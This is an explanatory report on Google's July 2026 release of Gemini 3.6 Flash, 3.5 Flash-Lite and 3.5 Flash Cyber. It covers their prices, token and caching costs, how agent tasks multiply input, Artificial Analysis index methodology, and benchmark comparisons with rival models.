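# Google's July 2026 Gemini launch: 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash Cyber

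## The three models and the Flash line before them

Gemini is Google's family of large language models, and the Flash models are the fast, mid-priced ones. On July 21, 2026, Google announced three additions to the Flash line: Gemini 3.6 Flash, a general model for coding and office work; Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper model for high-volume jobs; and Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialised model for finding and repairing security flaws in software. Google announced them in a blog post, *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*.

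Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite that day. Anyone could use them in the Gemini app, Google's chatbot. Developers got them through the Gemini API, which lets other companies' software send requests to Google's models, and businesses got them through the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. Google also added 3.6 Flash to the Gemini Enterprise app and to Antigravity, its tool for coding with agents, and began rolling out 3.5 Flash-Lite in Google Search. Google's developer guide listed both models as generally available, meaning ready for production use. But Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* still listed Gemini 3.1 Pro, the company's top model at the time, as a preview.

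Google did not release Flash Cyber at launch. It said that governments and "trusted partners" would get the model in a limited pilot, and only inside CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent system that searches code for security flaws, checks them and writes fixes. PPC Land, a trade news site, noted that Google gave no date more specific than "soon".

The launch also came without Gemini 3.5 Pro, the flagship, which was already late, as Constantin (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.6 Flash and a Mythos rival*, reported. Google said that partners were testing 3.5 Pro and that it would release the model broadly "as soon as it's ready". It added that it had started pre-training Gemini 4, in what it described as its most ambitious run yet. (Pre-training is the first large stage of building a model, in which it learns general patterns from a huge body of data.)

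### Where the models came from

Google introduced Flash as a smaller, faster tier alongside its existing Ultra, Pro and Nano models. In the Gemini 3 series, Pro models are the most capable, Flash-Lite models are the smallest and cheapest, and Flash models fall in between.

Google DeepMind announced Gemini 3 Flash on December 17, 2025, in *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you* (Kilpatrick, 2025). The model is based on Gemini 3 Pro, according to its model card, the fact sheet a developer publishes alongside a model (Google DeepMind, *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, 2025). Gemini 3.1 Pro followed on February 19, 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in March. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19 at Google I/O, its annual developer conference.

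The May release of 3.5 Flash blurred the line between Google's Flash and Pro tiers. Google billed the model as its "strongest agentic and coding model yet", and it beat the three-month-old 3.1 Pro on the coding and office-work tests listed in Neowin's *Google announces Gemini 3.5 Flash, its "strongest" coding model yet* (2026). 3.1 Pro still led on academic questions and abstract puzzles, according to the results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026). *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* argued that "Flash" now meant a mid-tier product, closer to Anthropic's Sonnet models than to its small Haiku ones, and no longer implied a clear cost advantage for agent work. Google's developer guide in July fits that reading, since it recommended 3.6 Flash as the replacement for both 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro.

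The version numbers don't reliably show which model each one was built from. Google built 3.6 Flash on 3.5 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), and it made Flash Cyber by fine-tuning 3.5 Flash (training it further on a narrower kind of work). But 3.5 Flash-Lite is based on 3.1 Flash-Lite, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), and 3.1 Flash-Lite was itself based on Gemini 3 Pro, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro is therefore the common ancestor of 3.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and the natural comparison for the new Flash-Lite is the old Flash-Lite.

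It is hard to establish what "based on" involves, because the model cards don't describe what Google changed from one model to the next. For the architecture, the 3.6 Flash card refers readers to the 3.5 Flash card, which refers them to the Gemini 3 Flash card, which refers them to the Gemini 3 Pro card. The models' knowledge cutoffs (the dates when their knowledge of the world ends) offer a small clue. Google DeepMind gives March 2026 for 3.6 Flash. For 3.5 Flash-Lite, it gives March 2026 in some domains and January 2025, the usual date for the Gemini 3 family, in others. Presumably Google trained both models on newer material at some point after Gemini 3 Pro, though Flash-Lite only in some domains.

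| Model | Purpose | Base model | Availability on July 21, 2026 | Context window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Coding, office work and multi-step agent tasks | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini app, API, Antigravity, enterprise platform and app | 1,048,576 tokens |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | High-volume, fast-turnaround work such as translation, classification and document processing | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini app, API, enterprise platform; rolling out in Search | 1 million tokens |
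| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Finding and fixing security flaws in code | Gemini 3.5 Flash | None yet; "soon" for governments and trusted partners, through CodeMender | No figure in the launch post; 1,048,576 tokens for its base model |

Gemini 3.6 Flash was the newest Flash model for about three weeks. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash in mid-August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) published measurements of it. Google later released Gemini 3.8 Flash, which became the most capable model in the line, according to Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*.

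### Tokens, context and thinking levels

Most of Google's claims about the July models concern tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A token can be a single character or a whole short word, and the software breaks long words into several tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at about 60 to 80 English words. Images, audio and video also become tokens before they reach the model.

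Providers also bill by the token. They charge one price for each input token (the question, the instructions and any attached files) and a separate price, several times higher in the Flash line, for each output token. Output includes the model's reasoning as well as its final answer, so a short reply can be expensive if the model reasons at length. Token prices are not quite comparable between companies, because each company splits text differently and the same page can come to more tokens in one system than in another. For this reason, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, converts its speed measurements to the tokens of one OpenAI system, but the prices it lists generally refer to each model's own tokens.

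Google charges a third price for cached input. Software built on a model often starts many requests with the same material, such as a long set of instructions or a codebase. Google's servers can store the processed form of that opening, and when a new request begins the same way, Google Cloud charges 90% less for the repeated part. The match has to start at the beginning of the request, so developers benefit from putting unchanging material first. According to Google's *Context caching*, the automatic version of caching does not guarantee savings. A stored opening lasts at most 24 hours, and most disappear sooner.

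The context window is the amount of material a model can take into account in a single request, including the conversation history. The July launch kept the window at a million tokens, the size Gemini 3 Flash already had in December 2025. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* estimates that a window of this size holds roughly 1,500 A4 pages. Output is limited to far fewer tokens, 65,536 for 3.6 Flash, or around 40,000 to 50,000 words.

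Finally, developers can choose how much the model reasons before it answers by setting one of four thinking levels: minimal, low, medium or high. According to Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash*, minimal means no reasoning for most queries, though the model may still reason a little on complex ones. Low keeps delay and cost down, and medium is a compromise that suits most tasks. The default is medium for 3.6 Flash and minimal for 3.5 Flash-Lite. Google advises leaving Flash-Lite at minimal for jobs like sorting or extracting data, and raising it to medium or high for tasks that use tools over several steps, because otherwise the model may stop using them too early.

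### Why agents multiply the bill

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a browser or a code editor. At each step, the model receives a record of everything so far and produces either an answer or a request to use a tool. Ordinary software then runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends the record back to the model. The tools Google built into both July models include "computer use", which lets a model operate the buttons and windows on a screen. Agents can also direct other agents. In one of Google's demonstrations, 3.6 Flash coordinated the work while 3.5 Flash-Lite generated 25 web designs.

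Total input grows faster than the number of steps, because the model has to process the whole record again at each step, and the record keeps growing. Suppose a task starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 1,000. Over n steps, the model receives 10,000n + 500n(n − 1) input tokens. That is 390,000 tokens for 20 steps and 5.95 million for 100, or about 15 times as many tokens for five times the steps. The token counts are invented, but a talk summarised in Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* did put agent tasks at 20 to 100 turns.

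Caching reduces the input cost a lot, since each request begins with the whole of the previous one. If every repeated token in the example got the 90% discount, the input would cost as much as about 65,000 full-price tokens at 20 steps and about 690,000 at 100 steps, which is still over ten times as much for the longer task.

Gemini 3.5 Flash showed this effect. It wrote 73 million output tokens on the same set of tests where Gemini 3 Flash wrote 72 million, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026). But it used far more input tokens, mainly because it took more turns on the agent tasks, and this added to the cost increase from higher token prices. Google presented 3.6 Flash partly as a correction, with fewer reasoning steps and tool calls per task.

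Delays also add up for the user, because an agent usually cannot start a step until the previous one has finished. The time spent generating output is roughly the number of output tokens divided by the model's speed in tokens per second, so a model can finish sooner by generating tokens faster or by generating fewer of them.

### What Artificial Analysis measures

Many of the figures that bear on Google's claims come from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests of models' abilities, speed and cost. The firm had access before the release, as it notes in *Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), and Google's launch post quotes it on 3.6 Flash's token savings and 3.5 Flash-Lite's speed. Where the two agree on those points, they are reporting the same Artificial Analysis measurement.

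The firm's main product is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a single score that combines several tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the version in use at the July launch, 4.1, on June 16. Half of its weight rests on three tests of agent work:

- GDPval-AA v2 (20%) sets office tasks that can run to 250 turns. A panel of AI models compares the results in pairs, and the firm turns the verdicts into an Elo rating, the system that chess uses to rank players, with human performance fixed at 1,000.
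- Terminal-Bench 2.1 (16%) has the model carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal.
- τ³-Bench Banking (14%) tests the use of tools in a banking setting.

The other half covers more exam-like material. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, counts for 12%. So does AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and gives separate credit for not making up an answer. The rest covers scientific coding, graduate-level science, physics problems and reasoning over long documents.

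Scores change a lot whenever Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index. Its *Gemini 3 Flash* (2025) gave that model a score of 71 in December 2025, but by May 2026 the same model scored 46. The index has since reached version 5.0.1, on which 3.5 Flash-Lite scores a third of what it did on launch day. Scores are therefore comparable only within the same version. The index also mostly measures work with English text. Artificial Analysis tests speech, visual reasoning and other languages separately, so the index leaves out some of what the Flash models can do.

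Version 4.1 added cost per task and time per task, which matter more than the score for a launch about efficiency. Cost per task is the average cost of the fresh input, cached input and output tokens used for one task in the index, each charged at its own price. Time per task is the average time the model spends generating output for one task, excluding any wait for tools to run. Both are better guides to real use than the list price or raw speed, because they account for how many tokens a model uses. But a single science question and an office job of 200 turns each count as one task in these averages, so a company whose work is all of one kind could see quite different figures.

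Artificial Analysis reported launch-day results for both July models at the high thinking level, but the default is medium for 3.6 Flash and minimal for 3.5 Flash-Lite. At those defaults, the models would probably cost less, finish sooner and score lower than the published figures suggest, with a larger gap for Flash-Lite.

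## What Gemini 3.6 Flash costs to run

Google launched Gemini 3.6 Flash at $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. The output price was 17% lower than Gemini 3.5 Flash's $9.00, while input stayed at $1.50 and cached input at $0.15. Even after the cut, 3.6 Flash cost three times as much for input and two and a half times as much for output as Gemini 3 Flash, the December 2025 Flash model, which cost $0.50 and $3.00.

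Gemini 3.6 Flash wasn't the cheapest model of its kind either, going by the rival prices that Google DeepMind lists in the model card:

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | $3.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $1.50 | $9.00 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $12.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | $1.00 | $6.00 |
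| Grok 4.5 (Elon Musk's AI company) | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | $3.00, temporarily $2.00 | $15.00, temporarily $10.00 |

GPT-5.6 Luna costs a third less than 3.6 Flash for input and a fifth less for output. Claude Sonnet 5 costs twice as much as 3.6 Flash at full price and a third more with its temporary discount. Grok 4.5 is more expensive than 3.6 Flash for input but cheaper for output. If both models used the same number of tokens and no input was cached, Grok would be cheaper whenever output exceeded a third of input. Agents usually read far more than they write, which favours 3.6 Flash.

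Google also charges more for Gemini 3.1 Pro when a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens, doubling the input price and raising the output price by half. The Flash models have no such surcharge.

### From token prices to the cost of a task

The cost of a task is the number of tokens of each kind, times the price for that kind, added up:

Cost = (fresh input × fresh price + cached input × cached price + output × output price) ÷ 1,000,000

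For 3.6 Flash at its launch price, the three prices are $1.50, $0.15 and $7.50.

Other charges and discounts can change the bill. According to Google, developers whose agents use Google Search get 5,000 free search requests a month and then pay $14 per 1,000, so ten paid searches would add 14 cents to a task. Storing material in the cache can add $1.00 per million tokens per hour at the standard rate. Google charges half price for its Batch and Flex services, which suit work that can wait, and 80% extra for Priority.

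Models with the same token prices can cost quite different amounts to run because they use different numbers of tokens. Google charged the same price for its next two Flash models, but Gemini 3.7 Flash cost $0.40 per task in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, 2026), while Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $0.58 (Artificial Analysis, *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash*, 2026).

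Google's case for 3.6 Flash is therefore based on token use as well as price. Google said the model uses 17% fewer output tokens than 3.5 Flash across the Artificial Analysis index, and up to 65% fewer on some benchmarks, including DeepSWE.

### The 65% claim

DeepSWE is a coding benchmark from the company Datacurve. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it consists of 113 long software tasks that Datacurve wrote from scratch, using 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. Every model uses the same agent program and attempts each task four times. Datacurve records the average cost, output tokens and steps along with the score.

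In June, 3.5 Flash averaged 276,000 output tokens per task at the medium thinking level on the DeepSWE (2026) leaderboard. A 65% cut brings that to about 97,000. Google was probably comparing against this run, since 3.5 Flash has the same score in Google's model card as on the leaderboard.

At list prices, the output bill works out as follows:

- Gemini 3.5 Flash: 276,000 tokens at $9.00 per million, or $2.48.
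- Gemini 3.6 Flash: 97,000 tokens at $7.50 per million, or $0.73.

That is a fall of 71%, but only in the cost of output. The average DeepSWE task cost $7.34 with 3.5 Flash, so output was about a third of the total. The remaining $4.86 presumably went on input, which the model processed again at each step, with an average of 86 steps per task. That amount covers 3.2 million uncached tokens or 32 million cached ones, so the model processed at least ten times as many input tokens as it generated in output.

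If 3.6 Flash needed as much input as 3.5 Flash, the average task would cost $5.59, 24% less than before. The saving is probably larger, because 3.6 Flash takes fewer steps, according to Google, and its shorter output adds less to the conversation history that is sent back as input. That history can include reasoning. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* describes a feature of 3.5 Flash that keeps reasoning tokens in the conversation between turns.

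Failed attempts cost money too. Gemini 3.6 Flash solves 49% of the tasks, compared with 37% for 3.5 Flash, so the cost per solved task would fall from about $20 to about $11 even with no saving on input.

The 65% figure is also high largely because 3.5 Flash was so wordy. It used 276,000 tokens per task, the most of the nine models on the June leaderboard, compared with 196,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 46,000 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. At about 97,000, 3.6 Flash would be in the middle of that group. On this kind of work, switching to 3.6 Flash could greatly reduce output for a team using 3.5 Flash but would probably increase it for one using GPT-5.5.

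### The 17% claim

The index covers a much broader mix of work. Artificial Analysis found that the average cost per task fell from $0.59 with 3.5 Flash to $0.50 with 3.6 Flash, both at the high thinking level. Splitting the cost into input and output helps explain why the saving was so modest, but this requires the number of output tokens per task.

That number follows from the speed measurements. Artificial Analysis clocked 3.6 Flash at 304 output tokens per second and 1.3 minutes per task. At that speed, 23,000 tokens take 76 seconds, which rounds to 1.3 minutes. If 23,000 is 17% less than 3.5 Flash used, then 3.5 Flash used about 28,000. (These are estimates, since the firm's speed figures and Google's prices don't use the same tokens.)

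| Average index task | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens (estimate) | 28,000 | 23,000 |
| Output cost | $0.25 | $0.17 |
| Input cost (the remainder) | $0.34 | $0.33 |
| Total | $0.59 | $0.50 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash uses fewer output tokens and each one costs less, so the output bill fell by about 31%. Output was about 43% of the old bill, so this lowered the total by about 13%. Cheaper input seems to account for the rest of the drop, though that difference is one cent and could easily be rounding. Output is now about a third of the total cost, so further cuts to output alone would save even less.

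Artificial Analysis described the fall as "~18%", but going from $0.59 to $0.50 is a fall of 15%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even the most favourable unrounded values, $0.595 and $0.495, give only 17%. The firm may have divided the nine-cent saving by the new cost instead of the old one. That gives 18%, which is how much more 3.5 Flash cost than 3.6 Flash.

The cost of the whole test run fell much further, from $1,041 to $727, or 30%, while output fell from 75 million tokens to 59 million, or 21%. These are the totals Artificial Analysis displayed in July, as reproduced in an article written for Velokey, an AI API business. According to the article, the 21% should not be merged with Google's 17% because they come from different evaluation contexts. More likely, both describe the same index with different weighting. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology*,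 cost per task weights each test by its share of the index, whereas a run total adds everything up.

Weighting matters because the tests differ so much in size. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 factual questions in the current version of AA-Omniscience and 220 tasks in that of the GDPval office test. Short questions need little input, so output makes up a larger share of a run total that includes thousands of them. At list prices, output made up about 65% of the $1,041, compared with 43% of the weighted cost per task. The weighted figure gives half its weight to agent tests, so it is probably the better guide for someone building agents. For someone asking many separate questions, the 30% may be closer.

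At $0.50 per task, 3.6 Flash costs less than the strongest models on the same version of the index but far more than the cheapest capable ones. In June, Artificial Analysis measured $1.78 per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and $0.99 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored 55 on the index, while 3.6 Flash scored 50 at about half the cost. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 44 at $0.04 per task.

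### What a particular user would save

Google's 17% is an average over many kinds of work, and its "up to 65%" describes a favourable case, long unsupervised coding in an existing codebase, so both can be true. Google says that 3.6 Flash makes fewer unwanted code edits there and gets into fewer execution loops, in which an agent keeps repeating actions without finishing. An agent that loops for dozens of steps wastes many tokens, so avoiding loops saves far more than making each answer slightly shorter. Tasks with few steps give a model little opportunity to loop, so the token savings on most of them are probably closer to 17%.

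Neither percentage is a saving on the total bill. Suppose output made up a share s of what a user paid for 3.5 Flash, and the amount of input stays the same. With 17% fewer output tokens, the total falls by about 31% × s. With 65% fewer, it falls by about 71% × s. A few cases show the range:

- **Summarising a long document.** Suppose the document is 100,000 tokens and 3.5 Flash writes 1,000 tokens of output, including reasoning. The task costs $0.159 with 3.5 Flash. With 17% less output, 3.6 Flash brings it to $0.156, a saving of under 2%.
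- **Hard questions with short prompts.** Here nearly all the cost is reasoning and answer, so s is close to 1 and the saving approaches 31%.
- **Long coding tasks like those in DeepSWE.** Output was about a third of the bill, which gives the 24% from before, plus whatever the model saves by taking fewer steps.

Caching makes input cheaper, which raises output's share of the bill. Artificial Analysis assumes each model's typical cache hit rate in its cost estimates. A developer with a lower hit rate would pay more than the index suggests, and the July cut would save them a smaller share of their bill. For an agent that takes dozens of steps, improving the cache hit rate could easily save more than switching from 3.5 to 3.6 Flash.

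The gap between 65% and 17% may reflect the thinking level as well as the type of work, because the DeepSWE figure for 3.5 Flash comes from the medium level and the index figures come from the high level.

### Why tasks finish in half the time

The time per task fell from 2.7 minutes to 1.3, a much larger improvement than the one in cost. Most of the gain came from generating tokens faster. The 17% cut in output alone would have reduced the time only to about 2.2 minutes. According to figures in the Velokey article, 3.5 Flash was generating 165 tokens per second in July, a little over half the 304 of 3.6 Flash. At 165 tokens per second, 28,000 tokens take about 2.8 minutes, close to the 2.7 that Artificial Analysis measured.

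However, 3.5 Flash was much faster at launch. Artificial Analysis measured over 280 tokens per second in May, and *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* put it at 204 soon after the launch. If the model had still been running at 280 in July, its 28,000 tokens would have taken about 1.7 minutes, and 3.6 Flash would have cut the time by roughly a quarter. So a good part of the halving came from replacing a model that had slowed since launch. Artificial Analysis also measured 3.6 Flash at 304 tokens per second before release, when it had no public traffic to serve, and its speed could fall in the same way.

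Even so, the improvement made Flash, which Google sells on speed, faster than the bigger Gemini 3.1 Pro. 3.5 Flash took 2.7 minutes per task in July, compared with 1.6 for 3.1 Pro in June. At 1.3 minutes, 3.6 Flash was also faster than xAI's Grok 4.3, which took 1.5 minutes and was the fastest of the leading models in Artificial Analysis' June comparison.

### The price rise in May

The July cut followed a much larger increase. In December 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) rated Gemini 3 Flash the most cost-efficient model for its level of intelligence. It used a lot of tokens, but they were cheap. In May, Google tripled input and output prices with 3.5 Flash. Running the index on 3.5 Flash cost $1,552, which was 5.5 times as much as on Gemini 3 Flash.

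Tripling prices alone would have raised the bill from about $280 to about $850. Nearly all the rest of the increase came from the extra input that 3.5 Flash used on agent tasks. Output was almost level, so the output bill roughly tripled, from about $216 to $657. The input bill must then have risen from around $65 to around $900, which implies that 3.5 Flash used more than four times as many input tokens.

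Gemini 3.5 Flash cost 75% more to run through the index than Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose token prices were a third higher. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed* reports that Google had said 3.5 Flash often ran at less than half the cost of competing models. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, saw the increase as Google following Anthropic and OpenAI in making newer models much more expensive.

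The 5.5-fold figure may overstate the cost increase for developers who used caching well. Artificial Analysis began reporting how cached input affects cost in its June revision of the index. By July, the cost of running 3.5 Flash through the index had dropped from $1,552 to $1,041, although Google hadn't changed the price and the model's output was about the same. Some of that drop came from different tests, but some probably came from the cache discount. The increase over Gemini 3 Flash was still almost certainly at least threefold, because prices tripled and the newer model used at least as many tokens.

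The July cut reversed only $1.50 of the $6.00 that Google had added to the output price, and none of the $1.00 it had added to the input price. If 3.6 Flash costs 15% to 30% less to run than 3.5 Flash, it would still cost roughly four to five times as much as Gemini 3 Flash on the May measure.

Google made a bigger cut in August, halving the price of 3.6 Flash to $0.75 for input and $3.75 for output through December 31, 2026. It also halved the cached price, but left 3.5 Flash at $1.50 and $9.00. At these prices, the average index task from July would cost about $0.25 with 3.6 Flash. The model still costs 50% more than Gemini 3 Flash did for input and 25% more for output. Its price is due to return to $1.50 and $7.50 on January 1, 2027.

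## How well Gemini 3.6 Flash codes and does office work

Google called Gemini 3.6 Flash "a step up in coding and knowledge work", and it beats 3.5 Flash on all eight benchmarks in the model card. In the same results, however, it trails GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in office work and most kinds of coding. It does better at operating a computer, reading charts and finding things in long documents. Artificial Analysis gave it the same overall intelligence score as 3.5 Flash.

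### The eight benchmarks

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (public set) | Fix bugs and make other changes in existing software projects | Share of tasks where the changed code passes the tests |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Complete long programming tasks in open-source projects without help | Share of attempts that pass a hand-written check of how the software behaves |
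| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Do 89 jobs by typing commands, from system administration to training models | Share of attempts that pass every test for the job |
| MLE-Bench | Enter past machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, a data science site | Usually the share of competitions where the entry would have won a medal |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operate a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard | Share of tasks that leave the computer in the right state |
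| GDPval-AA v2 | Produce finished files, such as spreadsheets and slides, for 220 office tasks | Elo rating based on AI judges' blind comparisons |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Answer questions about complex charts from scientific papers | Share of correct answers |
| GDM-MRCR v2 | Find one of eight very similar passages in a long conversation and repeat it | How closely the answer matches the original text |

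Some of these results are more independent than others. Artificial Analysis produced the GDPval-AA ratings for both Flash models, and the DeepSWE scores for 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro match the public DeepSWE leaderboard. Google DeepMind created GDM-MRCR and ran it on every model it compared in May, including rivals' models, according to its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026). The dataset is public, so others can check those figures.

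Google DeepMind gives these results in the model card:

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | Grok 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 54.2% | 55.1% | 58.7% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 12% | 37% | 49% | 67% | 54% | 54% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 73.8% | 76.2% | 78.0% | 84.7% | 83.3% | 80.4% |
| MLE-Bench | 42.6% | 49.7% | 63.9% | 47.6% | 43.2% | 66.9% |
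| OSWorld-Verified | 76.2% | 78.4% | 83.0% | 72.6% | — | 81.2% |
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | 965 | 1349 | 1421 | 1584 | 1535 | 1607 |
| CharXiv, no tools | 83.3% | 84.2% | 85.2% | 82.7% | 81.6% | 77.0% |
| CharXiv, with tools | 83.2% | 84.9% | 89.4% | — | — | 88.3% |
| GDM-MRCR v2, 128K tokens | 84.9% | 77.3% | 91.8% | 74.8% | 81.4% | 71.6% |
| GDM-MRCR v2, 1M tokens | 26.3% | 26.6% | 54.0% | — | — | — |

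### Coding

Gemini 3.6 Flash scores below Grok 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna on SWE-Bench Pro, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench. It trails them by 4 to 6 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 2 to 7 on Terminal-Bench. On DeepSWE, it trails Grok 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 by 5 points and GPT-5.6 Luna by 18.

Luna is the most awkward of these rivals for Google because its token prices are also lower than 3.6 Flash's. A developer who mainly wants a coding model would need another reason to choose 3.6 Flash, such as its speed or evidence that it uses fewer tokens on the developer's own tasks.

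The six models in the table span about 10 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 55 on DeepSWE. Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro are less than a point apart on SWE-Bench Pro, but 3.5 Flash solves three times as many DeepSWE tasks. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* argued that the close scores on SWE-Bench Pro had misled companies into thinking the top models were about equally good.

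The tasks explain some of the difference. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that DeepSWE problems are harder to diagnose and take more code to solve than those in the SWE-bench family, which mostly involve fixing bugs. Datacurve also never submitted its solutions to the open-source projects, so models are less likely to have seen the answers during training. DeepSWE is therefore probably the better guide to long, unsupervised coding, and SWE-Bench Pro to routine fixes.

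Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 49% of DeepSWE's 113 tasks, up from 37% for 3.5 Flash, a difference of about 14 tasks. The leaderboard gives a margin of 2 points either way for 3.5 Flash, so luck in a particular run is unlikely to explain the 12-point gain. But that margin only covers repeated runs of the same tasks, and the gain could be larger or smaller on a different set.

Google attributed the gain to fewer unwanted code edits and fewer execution loops. DeepSWE doesn't measure either one directly. It tests how the finished software behaves, so an unnecessary edit lowers the score only if it breaks something the tests cover. Loops matter more because, according to Epoch AI, an attempt counts as a failure if the agent runs out of time or fills its context window. Some of the 12 points could therefore come from 3.6 Flash getting stuck less often, even if it isn't much better at writing code.

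The gain on Terminal-Bench is tiny by comparison. An increase of 1.8 points is fewer than two of the 89 jobs.

MLE-Bench is the exception to the pattern. Gemini 3.6 Flash improved by 14 points, which put it 16 points ahead of Luna, 21 ahead of Grok 4.5 and only 3 behind Sonnet 5. Google called this a significant improvement in "ML Research", which is generous, because the benchmark's Kaggle competitions come with a dataset and a fixed measure of success, and choosing those is often a large part of real research.

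The agent program also affects coding scores. DeepSWE uses the same one for every model, whereas developers usually run a model in its maker's own coding tool. On July 17, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.5, running in xAI's Grok Build, a score of 76 on its Coding Agent Index, the same as GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex. On DeepSWE, Grok 4.5 scored 54% and GPT-5.5 scored 70%. Different tasks may account for much of that gap, but the tool probably matters too. So 3.6 Flash could do better or worse in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, than its DeepSWE score suggests.

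Google's weakness on DeepSWE didn't last long, since 3.8 Flash later beat most larger models on it, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash*.

### Computer use, charts and long documents

Gemini 3.6 Flash has the highest computer-use score in the table, 83.0% on OSWorld-Verified. It leads Luna by more than 10 points but Sonnet 5 by less than 2, and the model card has no score for Grok 4.5. The result matters for office work because the screen is the only convenient way for an agent to control many business programs.

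On the chart benchmark CharXiv, 3.6 Flash scored 4.5 points higher than 3.5 Flash when both could use tools, but only one point higher without them. Tools added less than a point to 3.5 Flash's score, so 3.6 Flash seems to have improved more at using tools on charts than at reading charts unaided.

Tools help Sonnet 5 even more, raising its score from 77.0% to 88.3% and cutting Google's lead from 8 points to about 1. The smaller lead is more relevant because an agent that reads charts will normally have tools.

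3.6 Flash has its largest lead over rivals on long documents. It scored 91.8% on GDM-MRCR at 128,000 tokens, 10 points above Grok 4.5 and 17 to 20 points above Luna and Sonnet 5. This fixes a weakness in 3.5 Flash, which had scored 8 points below the older 3.1 Pro.

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026), the 128K score is cumulative, so it includes shorter conversations, while the 1M score applies only to the full length. At a million tokens, 3.6 Flash doubled 3.5 Flash's score but reached only 54.0%. Users can fill the whole context window, but at that length the model is unreliable at picking the right passage from similar ones.

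GDM-MRCR also tests only whether a model can find and copy the right text, which is necessary but far from sufficient for reviewing a long contract.

### Office work

GDPval-AA uses tasks that OpenAI collected from professionals in 44 occupations. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. One task is to make a one-page PDF stage plan for a touring band, showing where each microphone and monitor goes, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The model can run code and browse the web during a task.

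Gemini 3.6 Flash has a rating of 1421 on this test, 72 points above 3.5 Flash and 186 below Sonnet 5. Under the standard Elo formula, a competitor rated d points above an opponent has this expected win rate, with a tie counting as half a win:

Expected win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Artificial Analysis' ratings appear to use the same scale. Its February article *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 nearly 150 points ahead of GPT-5.2 and gave the implied win rate as about 70%, which is also what the formula gives for 150 points.

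That example comes from the first version of the test. Version 2 set human professionals' work at 1,000, which lowered the models' ratings, but the gaps between models stayed roughly the same size. For example, 3.5 Flash led 3.1 Pro by 342 points in the ratings that Artificial Analysis published in May and by 384 on the new scale. The formula should therefore still give a good approximation:

| Opponent | 3.6 Flash's lead or deficit | Expected win rate for 3.6 Flash |
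|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +456 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +72 | 60% |
| Grok 4.5 | −114 | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −163 | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −186 | 26% |

Someone who replaced 3.5 Flash with 3.6 Flash could expect the judges to prefer the new model's work three times out of five, an improvement a user might not notice from a handful of tasks. The difference from Sonnet 5 would be much easier to see, because the judges would prefer 3.6 Flash only about a quarter of the time.

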